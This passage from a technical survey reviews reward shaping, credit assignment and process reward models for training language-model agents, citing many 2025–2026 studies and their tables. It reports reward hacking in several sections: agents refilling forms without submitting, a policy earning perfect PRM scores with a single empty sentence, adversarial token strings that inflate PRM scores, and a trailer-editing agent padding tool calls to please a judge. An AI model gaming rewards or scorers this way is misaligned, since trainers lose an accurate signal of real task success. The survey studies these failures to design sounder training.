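Hu and colleagues, who built the data-pipeline task described earlier, use this formula to estimate how much training is wasted. With groups of eight, the agent learns nothing from 66 per cent of groups if its pass rate is 5 per cent, and nothing from 92 per cent if its pass rate is 1 per cent. At the 5 per cent pass rate, groups of 16 reduce the wasted share to 44 per cent but require twice as many attempts, and no group size helps on a task the agent never passes. Before training, Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, passed only 3.2 per cent of their tasks when it tried each one once.

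A common fix is to discard the failed groups and run new ones until the batch is full. Every update then has a training signal, but the discarded rollouts still use compute, and the hardest tasks drop out of training.

### Grading unfinished work

Hu and colleagues instead reward partial progress, which a program can measure because it has access to the correct final result. To make a task, their generator first creates a complete and correct hidden world, such as a shop's customers, products and transactions. It then builds a graph of the stages the job requires and which stages depend on others. In the pipeline task, the agent must inspect the sources before reconciling the records, and load the records before checking the totals.

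Next, the generator writes the hidden world out as ordinary files and confirms that it can recover the world exactly from them. It then damages the files, following a recorded list of reversible defects. The files the agent receives therefore determine the correct result, which the designers know without having to solve the task. They made 1,170 tasks this way, in seven areas of computing and mathematics.

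The hidden world also contains the correct result of each stage, so a program can grade a half-built database. For the pipeline task it makes nine checks, including whether the output is readable, whether the tables have the right structure and whether the totals are correct. Each check v has a weight w, and the weights add up to 1. The program gives each check a score between 0 and 1, then lowers that score to the worst score among all the checks it depends on. With c̃ for the lowered score, the potential is

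Φ(s) = w₁c̃₁(s) + w₂c̃₂(s) + w₃c̃₃(s) + …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task has three checks: loaded records (weight 0.5), links between tables (0.3) and totals (0.2), each depending on the one before. If the records score 0.6 and the other two score 1, the plain weighted average is 0.8. Under the prerequisite rule, all three count as 0.6, so Φ is 0.6. An agent that writes plausible totals without loading any records gets no credit for them.

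The program recomputes Φ after every turn and pays the agent 0.25 times the change. If the agent submits its work and the verifier accepts it, the last turn also earns 1. Because Φ starts at zero, the rewards of a rollout add up to

R = 1[pass] + 0.25 × Φ(final state)

where 1[pass] is 1 for a pass and 0 otherwise. In one group of eight attempts at the pipeline task, two agents submitted incomplete databases, five ran out of tokens, and one built a complete database but never submitted it. All eight would have earned 0 from an outcome reward. With the added term, their rewards differed, and the one that finished without submitting earned 0.25.

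Training credits each turn with its return, which is the sum of the rewards from that turn onwards, minus the group's average return for the same turn number. If an attempt ends at Φ = 0.69, a turn taken when Φ was 0.26 has a return of 0.25 × (0.69 − 0.26), or about 0.11, even if the agent only read a file on that turn. Reading a file doesn't change the database, but the agent may need the information to make progress later.

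### Giving up the theorem's guarantee

The shaping theorem requires a final potential of zero, but that would give all the failed attempts in a group the same total reward again. Hu and colleagues therefore keep the final potential and accept that this changes the objective.

They do rank every success above every failure. A rollout that passes earns 1.25 and one that fails earns at most 0.25, so a policy that always passes is still the best. But as with the earlier bonus for finished stages, training can favour a policy that passes less often if its failures get further. Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen only when the pass rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. That limit depends on the weight of 0.25, which they fixed in advance and did not tune.

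Because partial progress earns reward, an agent could try to fake it. The designers admit a task only if 14 ways of cheating, including submitting empty files, copying the input and looking for the hidden answer, all score zero with both the verifier and the progress program. The potential must also rise to 1 along a correct solution and fall when the agent destroys finished work. Two separately written solvers must produce identical results. The solvers, the verifier and the progress program may not share any code, so that a mistake in one doesn't carry over to another.

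Such tests cover only the tricks the designers thought of, and an agent may find others during training. An agent that fooled the progress program but not the verifier would gain at most 0.25, which is less than the reward for a pass. In a group with no passes, though, that would be enough to affect the direction of the update.

### How much the progress reward helped

To compare reward designs, Hu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 264 of their easier tasks. They then gave it five attempts at each of 18 long tasks that experts wrote for the benchmark Agents' Last Exam. Scores run from 0 to 1 and include partial credit.

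| Reward used in training | Mean score | Mean of best score in five attempts | Tasks fully solved at least once | GPU-hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1 | – |
| Pass or fail only | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1 | 16.7 |
| Progress, compared with the average for whole rollouts | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1 | 10.9 |
| Φ itself paid on every turn, plus the outcome | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1 | 9.7 |
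| Full method | 0.29 | 0.40 | 2 | 9.0 |

The differences in score are small. The full method solved one more task than the others, and its mean score was 0.04 above that of the pass-or-fail reward. Each design had a single training run, so much of the difference could be luck. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) calculates that if results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, detecting a 5-point gain takes about 16 runs per method, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 99. By the same formula, a 4-point gain would take about 25.

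The compute saving was much larger. An update with the full method took 46 per cent fewer GPU-hours than one with the pass-or-fail reward, presumably because the trainer had fewer failed groups to replace.

The third and fourth rows of the table show variants that use progress differently in training. In the third, the trainer compares each turn's return with an average for whole rollouts, so late turns look bad because less progress remains after them. In the fourth, the agent receives Φ on every turn and gets no credit for what happens later. It can keep earning reward by staying in a promising state, much like the participant's agent in Hungry Thirsty that stood at the water. Hu and colleagues found that this reward led to longer rollouts, more of which ran out of tokens before submitting. The mean score was the same as the full method's, so it did not show this problem.

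After training on the full set of tasks, the 27-billion-parameter model solved five exam tasks at least once in five attempts, up from three before training. This gain reflects the new tasks as well as the new reward. On the pipeline task, the progress reward always gave the trainer something to compare, but neither the original model nor the trained one passed in eight attempts at each of 12 versions of the task within the token limit used in training.

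### Which turns should get the credit

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, studied how to divide credit among the turns of a rollout. Their agent, Qwen3-14B, handled customer requests for a simulated online shop in the τ²-bench benchmark. For each of five random seeds, they collected one batch of rollouts and trained several copies of the model on it, each with a different reward. They gave each copy only one round of policy updates, so differences in later experience could not affect the comparison.

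The binary reward was 1 if the final database was correct and 0 otherwise. The graded reward depended on how many of the required changes the agent had made. Like the binary reward, it arrived once per rollout. In the "evenly spread" version, every turn received the same advantage, as in ordinary GRPO. In the "progress turns" version, the trainer divided that advantage among the turns on which the database had moved closer to the correct state. As a control, another version gave the same shares to randomly chosen turns. The table shows the share of required database changes that each copy got right on 19 new tasks.

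| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.597 | 0.502 | 0.509 | 0.506 | 0.496 | 0.522 |
| Binary | 0.545 | 0.447 | 0.539 | 0.439 | 0.449 | 0.484 |
| Graded, evenly spread | 0.541 | 0.504 | 0.605 | 0.608 | 0.556 | 0.563 |
| Graded, progress turns only | 0.494 | 0.493 | 0.471 | 0.539 | 0.553 | 0.510 |
| Graded, random turns | 0.488 | 0.536 | 0.538 | 0.489 | – | 0.513 |

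The binary reward made the agent worse on four of the five seeds, while the graded reward improved it on four when spread evenly across turns. The gain disappeared when the graded reward was concentrated on particular turns, whether or not those turns had made progress.

Much of the benefit of grading came from scoring some failures higher than others. Under the binary reward, 65 per cent of groups contained rollouts with different scores, compared with 90 per cent under the graded rewards. Rounding the graded reward to 0, 0.5 or 1 worked almost as well, with a mean of 0.560.

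Zhou and colleagues attribute the harm from concentrating the reward to how little of the work the database check can detect. To exchange an item, the agent has to look up the customer, retrieve the order and find the replacement before it changes the database. Successful rollouts needed five to eight such tool calls, but in 98 per cent of rollouts all the measurable progress came in the single turn when the agent wrote the final change. Rewarding only that turn gives no credit to the preparation, and rewarding one random turn also leaves out most of the necessary calls. Spreading the reward evenly credits every necessary turn, along with some useless ones.

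The five-seed experiment is weak evidence for this explanation. When Zhou and colleagues retested four of their trained models, scores changed by −0.04 to +0.16, which is as large as the effects in the table. They reduced this problem by testing the competing versions of each seed together, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the evenly spread reward's advantage over the binary one is still wide, from 0.009 to 0.149. The difference between random turns and progress turns is too uncertain to show that the choice of turn doesn't matter.

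A larger experiment with 20 seeds supports the explanation better. It used a different model, ToolACE-2-8B, and a function-calling benchmark, BFCL. The total credit per rollout stayed fixed while the number of turns sharing it varied. Giving all the credit to one turn lowered the success rate by 4.8 percentage points compared with spreading it over every turn. The loss was 1.7 points when about three turns shared the credit, and there was no loss when all the tool calls shared it.

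Concentrating credit may still work if a program can check most of the necessary steps. In a small artificial task, it began to outperform spreading credit evenly once the program could check about four-fifths of those steps. Zhou and colleagues measured that share at only 12 to 20 per cent for the shop tasks and about 40 per cent for BFCL. They argue that a program that compares states can never check a step that only reads information, unless someone specifies which information the agent needed.

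These results are compatible with those of Hu and colleagues, who also give each turn its own credit. Hu's trainer includes all later progress in a turn's return, so the preparatory steps share in the reward for the final change. Zhou and colleagues tested a similar scheme on BFCL with five seeds. It had the highest success rate of the eight versions they compared, 2.5 points above spreading the same total credit evenly, though that difference could be due to chance. Both studies therefore support giving credit to the steps that make later progress possible.

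The pass-or-fail reward lowered the score in one study and left it unchanged in the other. Zhou and colleagues studied only the start of training and used different tasks and a different model, so their findings do not show that a longer run with a pass-or-fail reward would give poor results.

### Using the extra reward only to explore

An agent can also use dense rewards to find successful behaviour without making them part of its final objective. *RSPO* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this with two copies of the agent. It trains one copy for three updates on step scores from a learned model and lets it attempt the tasks. It then replaces the step scores with the real outcome rewards and stores the attempts. The main agent trains for three updates on outcome rewards alone, with seven-eighths of its data from its own attempts and one-eighth from the most successful stored ones. The cycle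 then repeats from the updated main agent.

The idea resembles policy-invariant explicit shaping, which also lets advice influence what the agent tries without changing the reward. Liu and colleagues tested it with Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the success rate, in per cent, over three seeds.

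| Model and task | GRPO | GRPO with reward swapping |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 69.0 ± 7.1 | 74.7 ± 1.2 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, WebShop | 65.1 ± 5.9 | 70.6 ± 4.3 |
| 7 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 78.4 ± 3.7 | 80.2 ± 1.8 |
| 7 billion parameters, WebShop | 68.5 ± 6.3 | 75.0 ± 1.6 |

Most of these gains are no larger than the variation between runs of plain GRPO, although they all favour the method. The method also uses more compute, because the second copy needs its own updates and rollouts. A fairer comparison is with a version that trains the second copy on outcome rewards instead of step scores. With the smaller model on WebShop, that version reached 64.1 per cent and the full method reached 70.6 per cent. This suggests that the step scores led to useful attempts that the main agent would not have made by itself. Late in training, agents trained with the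 full method also revisited states about half as often as those trained with plain GRPO.

When Liu and colleagues trained the smaller model on the step scores alone, its success rate on WebShop rose and then fell, while its average step score kept rising. So although the scores were useful for finding successful attempts, they were unsafe as the only objective.

### What training on whole tasks improves

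An agent can succeed more often without making better decisions on every turn. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares the quality of a model's next action in the same situations before and after GRPO training on outcome rewards. It uses two tasks in which a program can score single actions. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid, and the program can calculate the exact value of every move. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent writes code over several turns, and the program runs tests on each version.

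Training mainly taught the Qwen3-4B agent to recover from errors. The trained model chose a better action than the original model in only 43 per cent of the FrozenLake situations and 47 per cent of the coding ones. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, those figures rose to 66 and 67 per cent. After such a mistake, the trained model completed the task 51 per cent of the time in FrozenLake and 39 per cent in coding, compared with 39 and 23 per cent for the original.

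Recovery takes extra turns, so the benefit depends on how many turns the agent has. The table shows the percentage of tasks the model solved at least once in eight attempts, with a quarter of the normal turn limit and with the full limit.

| Training | FrozenLake, quarter | FrozenLake, full | Coding, quarter | Coding, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 61.6 | 34.0 | 48.3 |
| GRPO with the full turn limit | 28.7 | 72.4 | 29.2 | 59.0 |
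| GRPO with varied turn limits | 37.6 | 73.5 | 38.1 | 61.2 |

Ordinary training helped in both tasks under the full limit, but with a quarter of that limit, the trained agent did slightly worse than the untrained one. An outcome reward is the same for a careful solution as for one full of corrected mistakes, as long as both finish within the limit.

Accurate rewards for single steps can reduce this problem. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded each FrozenLake move by its exact value, the agent performed better under tight turn limits. BFCL has no such exact values, and two methods that estimate finer credit from the outcomes did about as well there as plain GRPO. The researchers' own method, shown in the last row of the table, varies the turn limit during training and keeps the reward unchanged. The agent sees the limit in its prompt and receives no reward if it runs out of turns.

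Hu and colleagues' progress reward would probably not fix the problem by itself. If an agent spoils a table and then repairs it, the loss and gain in Φ cancel, so the total is the same as if the agent had never made the mistake. Only the limits on turns and tokens discourage the agent from making and repairing such mistakes.

### Filling in the form without submitting it

Programs can also check progress too superficially. Verma describes a web agent that has to open a page, fill in a form, reach the review screen and submit. If each step is rewarded separately, the agent may learn to fill in fields repeatedly without ever submitting. Verma presents this as a general pattern and gives no measurements, but the incentive is the same as in the three-state task, where collecting a repeatable bonus yielded more reward than finishing.

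A potential based on the contents of the form would remove the incentive to repeat a step, because refilling a correct field does not raise the potential. Verma instead proposes a gate, which rewards the intermediate steps only if the agent completes the task. An agent that never submits the form gets no reward for filling in fields. But when every rollout in a group fails, the gate sets all the step rewards to zero, and the group again provides no training signal. Verma therefore recommends a strict gate only once the agent succeeds some of the time.

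Agents that have not yet succeeded still need some rewards. Verma proposes always rewarding valid commands and penalising unsafe or repeated actions. Agents would also earn rewards for progress before they succeed, but only when a program confirms that a field contains the correct value, because a click alone doesn't show progress. Rewards for efficiency, such as finishing in fewer steps, would be available only after the agent succeeds, because otherwise it could earn them by giving up early.

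The idea of gating came from Verma's experience with a search agent. Its reward added points for using evidence, keeping costs low and avoiding repeated searches to the points for a correct answer. During training, the agent improved on the side goals while the share of exactly correct answers fell, and the total reward looked healthy throughout. Verma then changed the reward to

R = F₁ + F₁ × sigmoid(F₁) × (side rewards)

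where F₁ measures how closely the words of the answer match the correct one, from 0 to 1, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A perfect answer earns 1 plus 73 per cent of the side rewards. For an answer with F₁ = 0.5, the share falls to 31 per cent, and a completely wrong answer earns nothing, however cheaply the agent produced it.

If an agent fills in a form perfectly but never submits it, a strict gate would give it no reward, while the formula of Hu and colleagues would give it 0.25, compared with 1.25 if it had submitted the form. Both methods reward submitting more, but only the formula distinguishes this agent from one that left the form blank. The formula requires a program that has the correct value of every field. Hu and colleagues have these values because they create the answer before the task, whereas the designers of an agent for real websites would have to work them out for each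 form.

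## Experiments with language-model agents: rewarding steps scored by a learned model

A program can grade unfinished work only if someone can specify what correct progress looks like, and usually nobody can do that for a half-finished argument or a rough edit of a film. In those cases, designers use a process reward model (PRM), which is trained to score individual steps, or prompt a general-purpose model to score them.

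### How a process reward model is built

One way to train a model to score steps is to have people label them. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels, each marking one step of a mathematical solution as correct, incorrect or neutral. A process reward model (PRM) trained on these labels picked correct solutions out of many attempts more reliably than a model trained only on whether the final answers were right. They used the PRM to choose among finished solutions, and did not use its scores to train the model that wrote the solutions.

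Human labels are expensive, so a trainer can instead score a step by the share of continuations from it that succeed. In mathematics, the trainer only has to give the model the solution so far and let it continue. An agent's steps also change files and web pages, and Zhang points out that feeding the text back to the model does not restore these to their state at that step.

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, gets around this by running the agent many times on each task and grouping the rollouts in which it took the same action a after the same history s. The label is the average return from that action onwards:

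Q̂(s, a) = (sum of the returns from a onwards) / (number of rollouts through s and a)

Suppose ten rollouts begin with the agent looking for a mug on shelf 1, and seven of them complete the task. With γ = 1, the label for that action is 0.7. Long histories rarely repeat exactly, so many labels for later steps come from a single rollout. The PRM, itself a language model, learns to predict the labels and can then score actions that didn't appear in any rollout.

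Lightman's human labels record whether a step is correct, while the Q̂ labels estimate how often this particular agent succeeds after taking it. A correct step gets a low Q̂ if the agent usually makes a mistake later.

Prompting a judge requires no labels. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) prompts Gemini 3.8 Flash to score a turn from the history, the agent's action and the tool's reply, and averages three such scores. It cites *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which found that labels estimated from continuations generalise worse than those from a judge or a person.

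### How step scores enter the advantage

Choudhury's PRM predicts final success, so its score for an action accounts for the action's later consequences. The trainer can therefore sample two actions from the same state and make the higher-scoring one more likely, without adding up scores over the rollout. A penalty keeps the new policy close to the one whose rollouts trained the PRM.

Zhao and colleagues add the step scores to the ordinary GRPO advantage. For turn t of rollout i,

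Aᵢ,ₜ = Aᵢ(outcome) + λ × (rᵢ,ₜ − μₜ)/σₜ

where rᵢ,ₜ is the judge's score, μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for the same turn number across the group, and λ is the weight of the step reward. Suppose one of four rollouts succeeds. With the sample standard deviation, which this method uses, the outcome advantages are +1.5 for the success and −0.5 for each failure. If the judge scores the four tenth turns 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the best of them is 1.22 standard deviations above the mean. With λ = 0.5, that adds 0.61. If this turn belongs to a failed rollout, its advantage is −0.5 + 0.61 = +0.11, so training makes it more likely even though the rollout failed.

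Neither method above meets the conditions of the shaping theorem, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes PRMs as a direct application of potential-based shaping. Zhao and colleagues use the score itself as the reward instead of its change from step to step, and Choudhury's policy trains on the PRM's predictions instead of the task's own reward. The *Guide* also rates PRMs as harder to hack than outcome rewards, but experiments give this claim little support.

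### DeepSeek-R1's objections

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its report on R1, a reasoning model that it trained largely by checking final answers. DeepSeek listed process reward models (PRMs) among its unsuccessful attempts and gave three reasons. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Third, a learned PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more compute and complicates training. DeepSeek still found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but judged their benefit in large-scale training too small to justify the extra compute.

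Agents largely avoid the first problem, because each tool call marks the end of a step, but the other two remain. In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller (2025) attribute the limited use of learned PRMs in reinforcement learning to expensive labels and reward hacking, and note that researchers have turned to estimating step rewards from outcomes. Interest in assigning credit to parts of a rollout has grown with the move to agents. Zhang's survey, which runs to July 2026, includes 56 methods for doing this, 31 of them designed at least partly for agents.

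### Training on step scores alone

Choudhury trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on ALFWorld's simulated household chores. Each round consisted of collecting 10,000 rollouts, training a process reward model (PRM) on them, and training the policy on the PRM's scores. Over three rounds, the success rate on new tasks rose from 64.9 per cent to 73.9, then 85.8, then 88.1 per cent.

Within a round, the gains did not last. In one run, the success rate fell from 82 to 70 per cent after 400 training steps, while the PRM's average score on validation tasks kept rising. Choudhury tried to detect the problem by training several PRMs on different parts of the data, but all their scores rose together. Averaging several reward models, which had helped McKinney and colleagues, cannot work when the models all overrate the same behaviour. The overtraining was visible only in the actual success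 rate, and frequent measurement of that rate takes considerable resources. Training a new PRM on the latest rollouts allowed further progress, much as fresh comparisons had in the earlier Atari experiments.

A PRM trained on few rollouts can also be too noisy. In another of Choudhury's runs, the success rate dropped from 64 to 32 per cent before recovering. Mixing in a second signal, based on an existing policy μ of moderate quality, made learning much steadier. The signal was

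r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the return that μ can expect from state s. This is the task reward plus potential-based shaping with Φ = V. Given equal weight with the PRM's original target, it led to a steady rise to 82 per cent, well above the 65 per cent of μ itself. However, V came from 70,000 rollouts of μ, so this run drew on much more data than the noisy one.

*AgentPRM* (2025), a separate method with the same name as Choudhury's, also trains its PRM to capture how much progress each step makes. It led to more stable reinforcement learning than other reward models in the text environments BabyAI and TextCraft.

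### Attacking the scorer

In mathematics, researchers can compare a PRM's scores with the truth. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested two families of open PRMs. Skywork's models (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, so the last step's score is used for the whole solution. Qwen's model (7 billion parameters) is meant to identify the first mistake, so a solution receives its lowest step score.

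The researchers first edited existing solutions and measured how the scores changed on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewording a solution or changing its length, which should have little effect, lowered the 7-billion-parameter models' scores by less than 0.05 on average. Inserting a false assumption lowered Qwen's score by 0.78 on average but Skywork's by only 0.15. Removing the question, which left nothing to check the solution against, lowered the scores by only 0.07 and 0.20, respectively.

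They then searched for 100-token strings that raised the scores of eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition. Adding the best string to eight other flawed solutions raised the smaller Skywork model's average score from 0.31 to 0.92. Such strings consisted mostly of formatting marks and connecting words like "Therefore". The larger Skywork model's score rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and Qwen's did not rise.

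Finally, Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with ordinary GRPO, using the PRM score as the only reward, and tracked whether its answers were correct. Under the smaller Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4 per cent. Under the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to stop after one sentence, which said that it would solve the problem step by step.

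This result is consistent with the Qwen PRM's resistance to the token attack. That attack only added text to a flawed solution, so the solution's worst step remained. A policy in training can instead omit the solution and write text with no mathematical claims, which therefore contains no mathematical mistakes.

To find out what the Skywork PRM had rewarded, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, while the untrained policy's average was 0.246. They therefore attribute 43 per cent of the gain from training to style. The other 57 per cent is weak evidence of better reasoning, because accuracy stayed close to zero.

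The experiment was a hard test for the PRMs because the policy was too weak to solve the problems. Training therefore had almost no correct solutions to reinforce, and there was no outcome reward to counteract the PRMs' mistakes. A stronger policy might have improved for a while first, as Choudhury's did.

How a policy exploits a PRM can depend on the labels used to train the PRM. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained on scores from a PRM that had learned from human labels began to give empty or nonsensical answers. When the PRM was trained on another model's labels instead, the policy stopped doing this but began to write its whole solution as a single long step, a less destructive way of exploiting the PRM.

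### Combining step scores with the outcome

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a real outcome reward limits such behaviour. Their agent edits film trailers, using a command line and eight tools for inspecting pictures and sound. They divided the released trailers of 49 films into short stretches and used these to create four types of task: choosing the right shots from a pool, putting shots in order, trimming each shot, and adding dialogue, music and transitions to a finished sequence of pictures. The last type, called Fine Cut, took the untrained model 87 turns on average, while the others took 15 to 22.

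The released trailer is the reference answer, and the agent never sees it. A program scores the choice and order of shots. For trimming, a program contributes 40 per cent of the score and Gemini 3.1 Pro the rest. For Fine Cut, Gemini 3.1 Pro gives the whole score. Gemini 3.8 Flash gives the step scores, so the agent cannot earn both rewards by exploiting the same model. However, the two models come from one developer and may share some preferences.

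Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B for 50 updates on 716 tasks, using four ways of assigning credit. The first was GRPO with outcome rewards only. The second added step scores with a fixed weight of λ = 0.5. The third kept that weight for 20 updates, reduced it to zero by update 30 and then used outcome rewards alone. The fourth, self-distillation, used no rewards and trained the agent to imitate the token probabilities of a frozen copy of itself that had extra information, either the reference answer or suggestions for each turn. The table gives average scores over four tests on 81 tasks from six other films. The fixed-weight score for ordering, 0.46, follows from the other figures in its row.

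| Training | Choose | Order | Trim | Fine Cut | Overall | Turns | Rollouts cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 42 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 45 | 0.3% |
| Fixed step weight | 0.482 | 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 82 | 44.1% |
| Decaying step weight | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 57 | 6.2% |
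| Self-distillation, answers | 0.606 | 0.267 | 0.219 | 0.162 | 0.277 | 41 | 1.5% |
| Self-distillation, suggestions | 0.129 | 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.044 | 12 | 0.0% |

With a fixed weight, the step reward rose throughout training, but the outcome reward declined after update 30. The agent had learned to inspect more images, reason longer and correct itself more often, all of which the judge scored well. By the end it made 166 tool calls per rollout, compared with 52 under outcome rewards alone, and in 44 per cent of rollouts it hit a limit before finishing. Its score for choosing shots was 0.482, while selecting every shot would have scored 0.478.

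The outcome reward was present throughout but did not prevent this, probably because the step term compares the quality of individual turns. A careful extra check can earn as much as submitting the work, and the judge's score need not depend on whether enough turns remain to finish.

Reducing the weight to zero removed most of the harm and kept some of the benefit. The final agent still looked at 130 images per rollout, compared with 84 under outcome rewards alone, and wrote longer reasoning. The step scores had encouraged useful habits early in training, and the outcome reward then reinforced those that led to finished work. Someone must still decide when to end the guidance, as with PIES, which phases out advice in a similar way. Zhao and colleagues chose updates 20 to 30 after seeing the curves from the fixed-weight run. For a new task, a designer would need a reliable outcome score and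 probably a trial run to set the schedule.

### Why the longest tasks benefited most

Almost all the advantage of the decaying weight came from Fine Cut, where it scored 45 per cent higher than outcome rewards alone. Across the other three types, it averaged 0.568, compared with 0.559 for outcome rewards alone.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that long rollouts contain a more even mixture of good and bad turns. They had the step judge label every turn of the untrained model as positive, neutral or negative, and measured the mixture in each rollout as

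2 × min(n₊, n₋) / (n₊ + n₋)

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative turns. A rollout with 10 good turns and 20 bad ones has a mixture of 0.67, and one with 18 good turns and 2 bad ones has 0.2. The average was 0.65 for Fine Cut and between 0.30 and 0.39 for the other types.

Step scores add little when most turns in a successful rollout are good, because giving every turn the same advantage is then roughly right. They help more when the rollout mixes good and bad turns and the judge can tell them apart, since a shared advantage would reinforce many mistakes along with the useful work.

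This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Fine Cut is also harder than the other tasks and, unlike them, relies entirely on a judge for its outcome score. The judge that supplied the step rewards also measured the mixture. The four tests of each agent repeated the evaluation but not the training, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

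### Rewarding a turn for making the answer more predictable

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) derives step rewards from a frozen copy of the original model, without training a scorer or using a judge. Its agents answer difficult questions by searching a collection of documents. After each tool call, the trainer calculates the probability that the frozen model assigns to the correct answer, given the transcript so far. A search that uncovers relevant evidence should raise this probability.

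Let ℓₖ be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after k tool calls. The remaining gap is dₖ = −ℓₖ + 0.1, and the next call earns

δₖ = log(dₖ / dₖ₊₁)

Suppose the frozen model initially gives each token of the answer a probability of 2 per cent, so the gap is 4.01. If the agent opens a document that raises this probability to 15 per cent, the gap falls to 2.00 and the call earns a reward of about 0.70. Halving the gap earns the same reward however large the gap was to begin with.

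A search often returns only a list of links, and the gap shrinks when the agent opens one. The trainer therefore gives each call a weighted average of its own δ and the next two, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. For example, if δ is 0 for the search, 0.70 for opening the document and 0 for the calls after that, the search gets 0.23 and the opening gets 0.29. The last calls of a rollout also receive a share of the outcome advantage. The result has a weight of 0.2 in the total advantage, and the outcome has a weight of 1. This method solves a problem that Zhou and colleagues had found with database checks, which could not detect the value of a step that only reads information.

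On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of long searches, Qwen3-4B scored 7.2 before training, 30.0 after GRPO on outcomes alone and 35.6 with TRACE. A larger model scored 36.4 with GRPO and 42.6 with TRACE. In a comparison of reward formulas, TRACE scored 35.5, while rewarding the plain change in log-probability gave 32.4. Tao and colleagues generally trained each version once and advise against reading much into small differences, but TRACE also beat GRPO on three other tests with both models.

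They argue that redundant calls, such as repeating a search, cannot inflate the reward because the δs over a rollout sum to log(d₀/d_T), which depends only on the first and last gaps. The terms cancel as in potential-based shaping, but the final potential isn't zero, so the best policy can change.

Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the argument applies only to the individual δs, not to the averages the agent is trained on. At the end of a rollout there are fewer later calls to average over, so opening the decisive document on the last call earns 0.70 instead of 0.29. Summed over all calls, progress on the last call counts about four times as much as the same progress on the first, so an agent could in principle gain by delaying its discoveries.

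An agent might also make the answer more predictable without finding any evidence. The frozen model reads the agent's actions as well as the documents, so a search query listing twenty candidate answers could raise the probability of the right one. Tao and colleagues do not report either trick, and the outcome reward limits what an agent could gain from them. But they found that putting too much weight on the turn reward reduced the score to 31.1, and looking too many calls ahead reduced it to 28.9, below plain GRPO. The method also needs a short, known answer, which a research report or a large code change doesn't have.

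### Using the agent as its own teacher

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping*, give the model written advice for the task only after it has finished its rollouts. With the advice in its context, the same model then computes the probability of each token it wrote earlier. Their method, ADRS, subtracts the turn's average log-probability from each token's log-probability and rescales the result. A token with a positive score fits the advice better than the average token in its turn.

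The scores within a turn add up to zero, so an agent can't raise a rollout's total by writing more text that fits the advice. The comparison between rollouts therefore still depends only on the task's outcome. ADRS adds the token scores to the outcome advantage from this comparison, which changes how strongly training reinforces each token.

With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, ADRS succeeded on 94.5 per cent of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 75.0 per cent for GRPO. SDAR, an earlier method that also teaches the model with written skills, reached 84.4 per cent and is a fairer comparison, because GRPO had no access to the advice. With a 7-billion-parameter model, ADRS was again better on ALFWorld, but slightly worse than SDAR on WebShop and on answering questions by search.

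The zero sum does not protect the agent from bad advice. A token that fits the advice well can become more likely even in a failed rollout, and if every rollout in a group fails, the advice is the only signal left. Zhang and colleagues note that preserving the best policy would require a fixed potential, which ADRS doesn't have. They include a gate meant to weaken the advice when confidence in it is not associated with higher returns. By their formulas, this gate has almost no effect in the version built on plain GRPO, because it multiplies all the token scores in a group by the same number, and the trainer then divides the scores by their standard deviation, which cancels that number. The gate can matter in the version that compares turns starting from the same state.

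The self-distillation runs in the trailer experiment had no outcome reward. Training the agent to imitate a copy of itself that had seen the answers changed almost nothing. When the copy instead received suggestions for each turn, imitating it reduced the agent's reasoning from 644 characters per turn to 59 and its overall score to 0.044.

### The process reward already inside GRPO

Sullivan and Koller prove that ordinary GRPO with outcome rewards already contains a process reward. When several rollouts in a group begin with the same tokens, the update treats that shared opening as a step and scores it by the average outcome of those rollouts. Their proof assumes one update per batch and a common version of GRPO that weights all tokens equally.

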